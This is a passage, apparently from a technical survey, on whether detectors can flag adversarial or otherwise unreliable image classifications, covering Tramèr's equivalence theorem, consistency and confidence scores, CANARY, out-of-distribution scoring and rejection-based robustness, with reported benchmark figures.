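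Miller and colleagues reported detection results that imply 75% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.9. If that were right, the theorem would yield a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best classifier in 2022 reached 30%. That would be a breakthrough in classification, which the detector's inventors never mentioned. Tramèr considers it much more likely that the evaluation missed successful attacks, because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack.

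All of the 14 detectors except those by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues imply a classifier better than the best of 2022. Some imply one that is only slightly better, such as an ImageNet detector that implies 7% where the best classifier had 5%. The comparison figures may also be somewhat low, since engineers usually train a classifier for one budget, and the standard L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5 rather than 1.45. That could explain a small excess but is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points.

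The MNIST result by Raghuram and colleagues cannot be right for a simpler reason. Their budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker can often replace a "3" with a genuine "5". The detector would have to accept that image when it is a clean "5" and reject the same pixels when they are an attacked "3". The researchers did use an adaptive attack, but it must have missed these easy changes.

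Results backed by a mathematical proof fit the theorem much better. A classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, so the converse implies that a slow detector can reach 39% at 8/255. Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues built a fast detector with a certified 37% at that budget. At 16/255, their detector reached 32%, compared with 33% for the classifier at 8/255. These two comparisons only modestly support the factor of two in practice. Tramèr also says that slow computation clearly helps with certification, because it can in principle check every image within the budget.

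### Do better classifiers make these results more plausible?

The comparison figures in the table date from 2022. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the networks on RobustBench and found that the most robust one for CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, less than two points above the 2024 record set by Bartoldson and colleagues.

Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so this network scores at most 75.28% at 10/255. The detector by Kimin Lee and colleagues implies 81% at that budget, which would still be a breakthrough. Another detector in the survey, by Ma and Liu, implies 96% at 2/255. By Bunzel's figures, none of the 98 robust networks in that ranking exceeds 95.23% even on clean images. The 20 networks in the L2 ranking average 76.36% at a budget of 0.5. The detector by Miller and colleagues implies about the same accuracy at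 nearly three times that budget.

Tramèr's hypothetical detector, with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, now looks less far-fetched. It implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, where the best current network must score between 75.28% and 93.6%. Researchers who use the theorem to check a detector therefore need up-to-date classifier results.

### Could more computation close the gap?

A detector's score implies that a robust classifier exists, but that classifier would be very slow. The check is therefore persuasive only if extra computation would not make robust classification much easier. Tramèr gives two reasons to think it would not. First, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that in one artificial problem, greater robustness requires more training data, no matter how much computing power is available. Second, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10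 training images, so the difficulty is in classifying new images robustly.

The scaling experiments by Bartoldson and colleagues complicate this picture, because robust accuracy rose as they used more computation, some of which generated synthetic training images. But progress was slow, and they estimate that even with unlimited data, matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. Tramèr's classifier also uses its extra computation differently, after training, to search around each incoming image.

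In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compared detecting harmful inputs with mitigating them, which means still giving a correct answer. They assumed that attackers and defenders both have limited resources. For classification, they proved that detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. For generative tasks, where an input can have many correct outputs, they constructed an example that allows mitigation but not detection, under cryptographic assumptions.

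*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a later version of this work, describes a generative task in which a defender needs extra computation after seeing the input, because no fixed model with the same training budget can withstand the attacks. This proves that computation at that stage can improve robustness. But the task is artificial and generative, so the result is little evidence that a long search would make an image classifier more robust.

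### The limit applies to reliability detectors too

Tramèr writes about detecting adversarial examples, but his definition lets the system accept a perturbed image that the classifier still labels correctly, such as a perturbed image of a cat that is still labeled "cat". The theorem therefore also limits a reliability detector that has to catch every error an attacker can cause within the budget.

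If a reliability detector for the CIFAR-10 network with 93.6% clean accuracy could flag every wrong label at any perturbation up to 8/255 and never flag a correct one, the system would have a robust accuracy with detection of 93.6%. The theorem implies that this system could be converted into a classifier with at least 93.6% robust accuracy at 4/255. A perfect attack detector for the same network, which accepts all clean images and rejects all perturbed ones, would get the same score and could be converted into a classifier with the same guarantee. Detecting errors instead of attacks therefore does not avoid the limit.

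### Cases outside the theorem

The theorem does not limit how well a detector can recognise ordinary mistakes. If ε is zero, it implies only that a detector with a given clean accuracy yields a classifier with at least that accuracy. A score may still separate right answers from wrong ones very well on unperturbed images or images with random noise.

Tramèr's result also doesn't rule out good detection of weaker attackers. The proof requires the detector to be right about every image in the search range, including images that no real attacker would find. Suppose a detector catches everything that an attacker without access to the network can produce, but accepts wrong labels on other images. It could still be useful, but Tramèr's search might return one of those wrong labels, so the detector's success would not imply a robust classifier. The operator would have to be confident that attackers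 won't gain access to the network.

The theorem covers a detector that its designers fix before the images arrive. Palumbo and colleagues instead trained their network on the incoming test images as well as the training set, a method called transduction. When it could reject inputs, the system scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against an adaptive attack they designed for it. Almost all of the benefit came from rejection. The score fell to 51.6% without rejection, but only to 72.5% when they left the test images out of the training objective. They note that their result is below Tramèr's "theoretical upper bound" of 79%, but this is weak evidence that the evaluation was sound, because 79% is only what the best classifier achieved at 4/255 in 2022.

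Some attacks have no distance that suits Tramèr's argument. An adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, changes a small block of pixels by any amount, and researchers measure it by the size of the block. This measure breaks the triangle inequality, because a single block covering two small patches in opposite corners would be almost the whole image. Tramèr's search could therefore reach images that the detector's guarantee for patches does not cover. If the detector withstands any two patches at once, a version of the argument still yields a classifier that withstands one patch, because the search can undo one patch and stay within the images that the guarantee covers. The argument does not extend to a detector built for single patches.

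## Can unreliable classifications be recognised, whatever their cause?

A reliability detector has to give low scores to wrong labels on attacked, noisy and ordinary images. Tramèr's theorem limits how well it can do this against worst-case attacks, but not on ordinary mistakes. The classifier's own confidence already separates ordinary mistakes from correct labels fairly well, but it can fail completely under attack. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that work in both cases, mainly by checking whether the output stays the same after a harmless change to the image or by estimating the probability of the true label.

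### Trading answers for accuracy

A selective classifier labels an image only when a score reaches a threshold. Its coverage is the share of images it labels, and its selective risk is the share of those labels that are wrong.

The classifier in the earlier invented example got 105 of 1,000 images wrong. Without rejection, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 10.5%. Suppose 80 of the errors are among the 200 lowest-scoring images. If the system rejects these 200 images, 25 errors remain in 800 answers, so coverage falls to 80% and selective risk to 3.1%.

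Plotting the risk against the coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. A random score leaves the risk at 10.5% throughout and has an AURC of 0.105. A perfect score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, which keeps the risk at zero until the coverage passes 89.5%. With an error rate e, the smallest possible area is

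$$\text{AURC}^* = e + (1-e)\ln(1-e),$$

or 0.0057 in this example.

Since this minimum depends on the error rate, AURC reflects the classifier's accuracy as well as the quality of the score. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports an AURC for the maximum softmax probability of 0.004 on STL-10 photographs but 0.174 on retinal scans. The networks misclassified about 37% of the scans, so even a perfect score would have had an AURC of about 0.08. For this reason, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) subtracts the minimum before comparing networks. AUROC also avoids the problem because it measures only how well the score ranks correct classifications above incorrect ones.

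A score can reflect the risk of error on ambiguous images, but it cannot separate the correct classifications of those images from the incorrect ones.

### Why confidence fails under attack

The two simplest scores, both computed directly from the classifier's output, are the maximum softmax probability and the logit margin. The logit margin is the gap between the top two logits, which is 1.9 in the Stanford example. With only two labels, the maximum probability is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), so the two scores rank images identically. With more labels, their rankings are usually similar.

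Both scores assume that a wrong label rarely gets a large lead. PGD breaks this assumption because it usually keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which lowers the true label's probability further until a wrong label has nearly all the probability.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, tested the effect of rejecting low-confidence answers from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. They set the confidence threshold to reject at most 5% of correct answers. On clean images, the accuracy of the remaining answers rose from 95.4% to 98.4%. On images from a ten-step PGD attack, accuracy fell from 0.22% to 0.18%.

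A classifier can even be more confident on attacked images than on clean ones. Across 14 CIFAR-10 networks, Kalita and Singh used low confidence as a sign of attack and got an AUROC of 0.370 against PGD with an L∞ budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. Rejecting the most confident answers instead would give an AUROC of 0.977 at 8/255, but it would also reject the clean images the classifier is most likely to get right, and an attacker could evade the rule by stopping the attack as soon as the label changes.

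Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed an attack that looks for a small L2 perturbation and lets the attacker choose how confident the wrong answer will be, by setting how far the wrong label must lead the others. Bahat and colleagues found that raising this lead slightly on ImageNet hardly changed the size of the perturbation but made confidence a much worse detector. On CIFAR-10, they could push confidence's AUROC to 0.5 or below.

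### Comparing an image with its mirror image

The detector by Bahat and colleagues uses a different kind of evidence. It runs the classifier on the image x and on a transformed copy t(x), such as its mirror image, and measures how far apart the two lists of probabilities are. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_c F_c(x)\,\ln\frac{F_c(x)}{F_c(t(x))},$$

where F_c is the probability of label c. The system rejects the image if D exceeds a threshold. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives "cat" a probability of 0.90. If the mirror image gets 0.85, D is about 0.01. If the mirror image gets 0.30, D is about 0.79.

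The transformation should not change the picture's content, so the researchers used mirroring, slight zooms, small shifts and changes of brightness. The method needs no retraining and only one extra run of the classifier. Mirroring can still work on a classifier trained with mirrored pictures, because such training rewards the right label on each version separately and doesn't require the two outputs to match. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with mirrored pictures and one without, gave similar detection results.

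The detector worked very well against attackers who didn't know about it. With the mirror image as the copy, it had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 against the Carlini-Wagner attack when the attacker accepted any wrong label. Unlike confidence, it also kept working when the attacker increased the wrong label's lead over the other labels.

The gains on ordinary mistakes were much smaller:

| Images | Maximum softmax probability | Divergence | Trained detector |
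|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.875 |

On versions of the STL-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers that had some adversarial training, divergence did slightly worse than confidence. The last column shows results for a small network that Bahat and colleagues trained to predict errors from the logits for the image and five transformed copies. It was the best of the three, but they recommend it only for ordinary mistakes because an attacker could exploit a trained detector more easily. They suggest that a system could first reject attacks by divergence and then apply the trained network to the rest, so the unified method needs two detectors to do both tasks well.

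They also tested attackers who knew the detector and wanted a particular wrong label on ImageNet. The detector's threshold allowed 1% false positives. Every attack got past the basic detector with mirroring, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged 18 steps on the 0–255 scale, up from 12 for an attack that ignored the detector. The researchers then divided the logits by 0.12 before applying the softmax, which makes the divergence depend almost entirely on the top few labels. With this change, 53% of attacks got through, and the largest pixel change averaged 51 steps, which people could easily see.

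This success may depend on how the attack searched. Dividing by 0.12 turns a margin of 2 into almost 17, which leaves the second label with a probability below one in ten million. The gradient then gives an attack almost no guidance, so a better search might succeed with smaller changes. When attackers accepted any wrong label, the largest change they needed already averaged only 19.5 steps, which people could not easily notice. Bahat and colleagues consider this case less interesting because ImageNet contains many similar classes, such as related dog breeds. But a reliability detector has to catch every wrong label, including one the attacker didn't choose.

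### The probability of the true label

Pang and colleagues start from the probability the classifier gives to the true label, a score that nobody can compute in use because the true label is unknown. Suppose the classifier gives its top label a probability p above one half. The true label's probability is then p if the top label is right, and at most 1 − p, which is below one half, if it is wrong. A threshold of one half on this score therefore separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, whether an attack, noise or a badly learned category caused the error.

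Without the condition on p, the true label can have a higher probability in a wrong classification than in a right one. Suppose a classifier gives one image probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first label is the true one. It gives another image 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, and the second label is the true one. The true label then has a probability of 0.40 in the right classification and 0.45 in the wrong one.

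The true label is unknown when the classifier is in use, so the system has to estimate the probability that the classifier gives it. Pang and colleagues add a small network that takes the classifier's internal features as input and returns a number A between 0 and 1. The estimate is p × A, where p is the probability of the predicted label. Ideally, A equals the true label's probability divided by p, which is 1 whenever the classifier is right. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.80 and "dog" 0.15 but the picture shows a dog, the ideal A is 0.15 / 0.80 = 0.1875 and the estimate is 0.15. They train both networks together on attacked images whose labels they know.

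The separation survives a limited error in A. Suppose A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and p exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), which is the same as p(1 − ξ/2) > 1/2. Write q for the true label's probability. Then

$$\text{right answer: } pA \ge p\left(1-\tfrac{\xi}{2}\right) > \tfrac12, \qquad \text{wrong answer: } pA \le q + \tfrac{p\xi}{2} \le 1-p\left(1-\tfrac{\xi}{2}\right) < \tfrac12.$$

The step from q to 1 − p holds because p and q add up to at most 1. With ξ = 0.2, for example, A may be off by up to 0.1 and p must exceed 0.556. But the operator cannot check the error in A for a given image without knowing the true label. In the experiments, only about half of the attacked images met the conditions.

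The next table gives the accuracy of the accepted answers for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks when each score may reject at most 5% of correct answers:

| Score | Clean images | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 82.7% | 53.6% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.4% | 57.2% |
| Estimated probability of the true label | 86.9% | 58.4% |
| Actual probability of the true label | 96.6% | 88.8% |

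A separately trained network estimates the true label's probability, so differences of about a point mean little. Comparisons with matched training also showed gains of about one point under attack. Estimating the probability therefore loses almost all the benefit of knowing it. This is unsurprising, because a network that could estimate it reliably under attack would need much of the information that identifies the correct label.

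The estimate remained effective in the adaptive tests. Fooling both the classifier and the detector required an L∞ perturbation about 2.6 times as large as fooling the classifier alone. But Pang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if its score was above the median for the training images. A system with that threshold would reject half of its training images. Attacks on a system that rejects far fewer images should need smaller perturbations.

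### How much does stability add to confidence?

Kalita and Singh asked whether checks like the mirror-image test provide information that the original output lacks. They applied six mild changes to each image: a rotation by two degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. They then computed

- label stability S, the share of the six changes that leave the label the same;
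- confidence deviation D, the average change in the maximum softmax probability;
- the consistency score, the average of S and 1 − D.

If five of the six changes keep the label and the confidence moves by 0.06 on average, S is 0.83 and the consistency score is 0.89.

They first proved how a label change depends on the margin. As in the proof for the Lipschitz-margin detector, the difference between two logits can change by at most √2 times the length of the shift Δ in the whole list. A label change has to close the margin γ, so it requires

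$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2.$$

The margin in the Stanford example is 1.9, so the shift must be at least 1.34 long. The Lipschitz-margin detector bounds this shift for every perturbation within a budget, whereas Kalita and Singh measure it for six specific changes.

Running the classifier on changed copies of an image can help only if wrong answers tend to shift by different amounts from right answers with the same original output. To test this, the researchers sorted clean images into ten groups by margin and checked within each group whether a larger shift indicated an error. The average AUROC was 0.515, close to guessing. Wrong answers change more often under mild changes mainly because their margins are small, and the margin can be read from the original output without extra runs.

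The consistency score did worse than confidence at finding ordinary errors in every family of networks:

| Networks | Maximum softmax probability | Logit margin | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks with only the last layer retrained | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Vision transformers with only the last layer retrained | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
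| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| A mixture of 13 networks | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |

On the convolutional networks in the first row, the score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Label stability does badly partly because six changes allow only seven possible values, so many images tie. Its AUROC was 0.508 among answers with at least 90% confidence, where an operator most needs a second opinion.

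These results cast doubt on the small advantage that divergence had over confidence in the earlier experiments. Kalita and Singh also tested a divergence score on the 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, and it didn't beat confidence, although their changes did not include mirroring. The only score of this type that beat confidence was the average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies, with an AUROC of 0.939 against 0.920. Extra copies can therefore improve a confidence estimate when the system averages the outputs instead of measuring their disagreement.

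A more practical use of the inequality is to provide a guarantee without labelled images. An operator takes 1,000 typical images, applies the six changes to each, and records √2 times the length of the largest logit shift for each image. For a 5% limit, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these values. The system certifies a new image if its margin exceeds the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, there is at most a 5% chance that the system certifies it and one of the six changes still alters its predicted label.

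This held in all 84 runs. The classifiers correctly labelled 98.9% of certified images and 82.6% of the others. But the system certified only 23% of images on average, and only 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The guarantee covers only the six changes, so an attacker can still look for another perturbation that alters the label of a certified image.

### When confidence is misleading

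Stability becomes useful when something has inflated the classifier's confidence. Kalita and Singh measured this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted images. On the four kinds of noise, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Checking stability under blur alone did even better, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blur removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. On images that were already blurred, the consistency score's AUROC was about 0.04 lower than the margin's.

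One remedy is to train a score that combines confidence with stability and learns when to rely on stability, but this helps only if the designers already have labelled examples of something close to the corruption the classifier will meet. On noisy images, adding stability to confidence raised the AUROC by 0.13 when the training data included labelled examples of the same noise, by 0.067 when the data contained other kinds of noise instead, and by 0.002 when it contained only other families of corruption, such as blur and fog.

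The effect was larger in the attack experiment. Kalita and Singh predicted beforehand that consistency would detect attacks and the resulting errors better than confidence. They attacked 500 images for each of the 14 networks with PGD, which did not use any information about the detector. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. On a mix of clean and attacked images, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.32 for confidence. The prediction held for every network and budget they tried.

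The score fell as the attacks grew stronger, to 0.80 at 4/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. Stronger attacks can push an image further past the decision boundary, where mild changes rarely reverse the label. Measuring how far the classifier's internal features moved under the same six changes worked better, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.94. The Mahalanobis distance worked better on stronger attacks, reaching 0.88 at 8/255.

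An adaptive attacker can look for a wrong label that is also stable. Kalita and Singh added a penalty for instability to the attack's objective and varied its weight on four of the networks:

| L∞ budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC, clean against attacked | AUROC, right against wrong: consistency | AUROC, right against wrong: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
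| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

With a weight of 5 at 4/255, detection fell to 0.09 because the attacked images were almost always more stable than clean ones. The score therefore failed to detect attacks, but only 6% of these attacks changed the label. When used to detect unreliable classifications, the score still ranked right answers above wrong ones 86% of the time. However, many of the wrong answers at this setting were probably ordinary mistakes not caused by the attacks, so the 86% is weak evidence of how well the score detects the few successful attacks.

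The middle setting is more worrying for an operator because 70% of the attacks succeeded. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so even at 0.87 many of the accepted labels can be wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 attacked images have the wrong label, and a threshold rejects 80% of wrong answers and accepts 80% of right ones, which is roughly what such an AUROC allows. The system then returns 24 right labels and 14 wrong ones, a selective risk of 37%. Kalita and Singh tried only one adaptive objective with 20 steps and make no claim of robustness, so a better attack might combine high success with high stability.

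### Errors that are both stable and confident

Some ordinary mistakes also stay the same when the image is changed mildly. The convolutional networks in Kalita and Singh's study classified only 62% to 65% of a set of retinal scans correctly into four categories, but their average consistency scores were 0.93 to 0.95. One network recognised only 12% of the scans that showed drusen (deposits under the retina), and its wrong answers for these scans were as stable as its other answers.

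Part of the cause was that only 8% of the training scans showed drusen, compared with a quarter of the test scans, so the networks had learned to favour common conditions. Kalita and Singh reproduced this on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the training set. The network then recognised birds and cats 9% of the time, yet 82% of its labels for them stayed the same under the mild changes. Correcting the logits for the true frequency of each category removed most of the effect on CIFAR-10 and about 40% of it on the scans. A stability check cannot replace this correction, because a bias towards common categories affects the original image and its changed copies in the same way.

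Shin and Kim looked for missing evidence inside the network instead. The vision transformer they studied describes each image by 768 features before it computes the logits. For any given image, small changes to these features affect the maximum softmax probability only if they are along one particular direction. Changes in the other 767 directions have almost no effect, even if they make the image unlike anything in the training set.

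Their detector, CANARY, measures how unusual an image is for the label it received. It works in four steps:

1. It takes the features of all training images that the classifier got right and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most. These mostly contain the differences between classes, which the confidence score already reflects.
2. For a new image labelled "cat", it measures the distance between the remaining features and those of the 100th nearest training cat.
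3. It converts this distance and the confidence into two percentiles, s_r and s_m, by comparing them with the values for correctly classified validation images. A low percentile is a warning.
4. It combines them as w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, where w is the weight on confidence.

The best weight on confidence was between 0.70 and 0.95, depending on the network. With w = 0.9, lowering an image's distance percentile from 0.50 (ordinary) to 0.02 (very unusual) reduces the combined score as much as lowering its confidence percentile from 0.60 to 0.42.

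Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks, each with 77 sets of corrupted or unusual photographs. By excess AURC, it was at least as good as confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons. But the improvements were small. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the vision transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 for the network with the weakest confidence score. Shin and Kim chose every setting using ordinary validation images, so the results are good evidence that the method is safe to add, though weaker evidence that it catches many confident errors.

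CANARY also misses wrong answers whose features are typical of the wrong class. An attacker could produce such images deliberately, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far have already designed their training attack to make activations resemble those of genuine images of the wrong class. Shin and Kim leave attacks to future work.

### Images from outside the label set

A classification can also be unreliable because the image is out-of-distribution, meaning that it doesn't belong to any of the classifier's categories or comes from a different kind of source than the training images. Most research on detection covers either these images or ordinary mistakes, but not both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, score both together by counting every accepted out-of-distribution image as an error. If the selective classifier in the earlier example accepts 50 pictures of unknown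 objects as well as its 800 ordinary images, its selective risk rises from 3.1% to (25 + 50)/850, or 8.8%.

Some systems give each image two scores, one for whether it belongs to the training distribution and one for whether its label is right, and answer only if both exceed their thresholds. They use both because a network can be better than another at one task and worse at the other. A CIFAR-100 network trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of pictures into each other, was better than an ordinary network at detecting that handwritten digits were outside the training distribution, but its confidence was worse at separating its wrong labels from its right ones on CIFAR-100.

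The main comparison favours two scores over one by design. It uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, and the second score's threshold can be set low enough to accept everything, so adding that score can never make the result worse. The comparison measures F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) with recall (the share of in-distribution images that the system accepts and classifies correctly). On CIFAR-100, adding a second score to confidence raised F1 from 67.42 to at most 67.67 when the out-of-distribution images resembled the training set, and from 57.0 to at most 59.2 when they were very different, such as digits and textures.

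In a fairer test, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds in advance, using CIFAR-10 pictures as the foreign images, and then tested the system with handwritten digits. F1 was 24.4 for confidence alone, 24.9 for an out-of-distribution score alone and 26.0 for both. With the best thresholds for the test data, the two scores together would have reached 31.9. Adding the out-of-distribution score to confidence therefore helped a little, but much less than knowing which foreign images to expect would have.

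The foreign images in these tests were unperturbed. An attacker could alter a picture of a horse until a classifier for cats and dogs labels it a dog with near-total confidence. The confidence score would then accept the image for the same reason it accepts attacked photographs of cats. The second score would need its own test against an adaptive attack.

### Does one score serve every cause?

The 14 CIFAR-10 networks that Kalita and Singh tested allow a direct comparison. The first column of figures is the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on clean images, and the others are for separating clean images from attacked or foreign ones:

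| Score | Ordinary errors | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.920 | 0.370 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Consistency score | 0.904 | 0.829 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Movement of internal features | below 0.920 | 0.914 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.811 |

None of these scores is best for every cause. The consistency score never falls below 0.72, but in every column another score is higher, and an adaptive attacker can defeat it when it is used to detect attacks. The movement of internal features is the best of the three against these attacks but the worst on both sets of foreign images. An operator could run several checks and reject an image if any of them flags it, but each check also rejects some correct answers. Three checks that each reject 5% of correct answers could together reject up to 15%.

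The ideal single score would be the probability that the label is right, given everything the system can measure. This probability depends on how common each cause of error is. Suppose 60% of clean images get a confidence above 99%, and 1% of those answers are wrong, while 95% of attacked images get a confidence above 99%, and all of those answers are wrong. About 1.2% of all answers with this confidence are then wrong if one image in 1,000 is attacked, and about 16% if one image in ten is attacked.

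The same measurement can therefore justify accepting a label in one setting and rejecting it in another. Designers who tune a score on clean images are in effect assuming that attacks never happen. To recognise unreliable labels whatever their cause, an operator needs some estimate of how often attacks occur, even if they only want to avoid acting on a wrong label.

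## Should a perturbed image be rejected if it can still be classified?

If an attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat and the classifier still labels it "cat", an attack detector should reject the image and a reliability detector should accept it. The better choice depends on the consequences of rejecting the image. Robust accuracy with detection does not penalize rejecting a perturbed image, so a system can score well while rejecting many images that it could have labelled correctly.

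### Rejection at no cost

In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) argue that a system under attack doesn't have to find the right label as long as it detects its own uncertainty. A diagnostic model can then recommend further tests. A self-driving car can avoid the object, come to a controlled stop or hand control to a person. All of these are much better than acting on a wrong label.

They therefore count two kinds of error. Natural error is the share of unperturbed images that the system mislabels or rejects. Adversarial error is the share of images for which some perturbation within the budget makes the system accept a wrong label. The objective is to minimise

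$$R = R_{\text{nat}} + \lambda R_{\text{adv}},$$

where λ sets how much adversarial errors matter. A large λ suits uses where failures are very costly and rejections are cheap. The formula has no term for rejecting a perturbed image.

Their simplest system rejects any image within a distance γ of the decision boundary of an adversarially trained classifier. Let F(m) be the share of clean images that the classifier either mislabels or labels correctly from less than m away from the boundary. They prove that

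$$R_{\text{nat}} = F(\gamma) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{adv}} \le F(\epsilon - \gamma).$$

Suppose the budget is 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, and the classifier's robust error F is 10% at 0 steps, 15% at 2, 22% at 4, 30% at 6 and 40% at 8. Without rejection, the natural error is 10% and the adversarial error is 40%. Rejecting inputs within 2 steps of the decision boundary raises the natural error to 15% and lowers the adversarial error to at most 30%. Rejecting inputs within 4 steps makes the natural error 22% and the adversarial error at most 22%, which is the robust error at half the budget, as in Tramèr's theorem.

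Laidlaw and Feizi also trained a single network with "abstain" as an extra label, and report that it had lower rates of both kinds of error than the distance rule. One explanation they suggest is that a single distance threshold doesn't suit every part of the input space.

Even when rejecting perturbed images carries no penalty, a system that can reject images performs worse on clean ones. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that, for problems with two labels, rejection can improve robustness only by worsening performance on clean data, whatever method selects the images to reject.

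### Rejecting more as the perturbation grows

A system can also treat small and large perturbations differently. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) add a null label whose probability rises with the size of the perturbation. They too thought that discarding an input may do little harm. They tied the null label's probability to perturbation size because test images always differ slightly from training images, so a classifier trained to reject every change would perform poorly on clean test images.

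One method trains a classifier to reject perturbed images by adding a null label. It first measures how many pixels an attack must change to fool the classifier on each validation image. If changing up to a certain number of pixels fools the classifier on 40% of the images, the null label gets a probability of 0.4 for that number of pixels. The method then trains the classifier on perturbed images with these probabilities as targets. On MNIST, the target for a clean "3" gives the label "3" a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 among the other digits. When the null probability is 0.4, the target for "3" falls to 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, so the classifier should still return "3". It should reject the image once the null probability exceeds about 0.47.

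The researchers tested this with attacks made on a substitute classifier. None of the attacks on MNIST produced a wrong digit, and fewer than 10% of those on photographs of traffic signs produced a wrong sign. The classifier usually kept the original label for small perturbations and returned the null label for large ones, and it made its mistakes on medium-sized perturbations. An attacker with access to the real classifier would probably do better. The scheme also uses one curve for all images, so a neat digit and a barely legible one get the same null probability if the attacker changes the same number of pixels.

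Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, lowers the classifier's confidence instead of adding a label. For a perturbation of L∞ size r within the training budget ε, the target probability of the true label is

$$w + \frac{1-w}{K}, \qquad \text{where } w = \left(1-\frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^{10}$$

and K is the number of labels. For MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the target is 1 for a clean digit, 0.55 at a size of 0.02 and 0.12 at 0.1, where it is already close to a guess among ten labels. The system rejects images with low confidence, using a threshold that at least 99% of correctly classified clean images pass.

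Stutz and colleagues made the fall steep so that the network would learn to keep its confidence low beyond the training budget, where ordinary adversarial training often fails. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, the error rate among attacked images that could pass the threshold was 11.9%, compared with 100% for an adversarially trained network whose threshold was set in the same way. On clean CIFAR-10 images, before any rejection, their network's error rate was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for the adversarially trained network.

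### Rejecting images that have hardly changed

The method succeeds against large perturbations, but the network can also reject images with very small ones. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, trained such a network on MNIST and attacked it with perturbations of up to 0.4. It rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50%. But for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected a version perturbed by no more than 0.02, or about 5 steps on the 0–255 scale. If rejecting images perturbed this little counts as an error, its robust accuracy falls to 0.6%.

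The training target helps explain this result. The network is trained to lower its confidence to 0.55 for a perturbation of 0.02 and to have a confidence close to 1 on nearly all clean digits, so a threshold that clean digits pass can easily exclude the perturbed ones. The perturbed digits are still easy to read, and other networks classify most of them correctly under much larger perturbations.

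Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that rejects a slightly perturbed "speed limit 60" sign. The car may be unable to respond on its own, so a person has to step in and adjust the speed. An attacker could disrupt the system this way repeatedly without ever producing a wrong label.

### Putting a price on rejection

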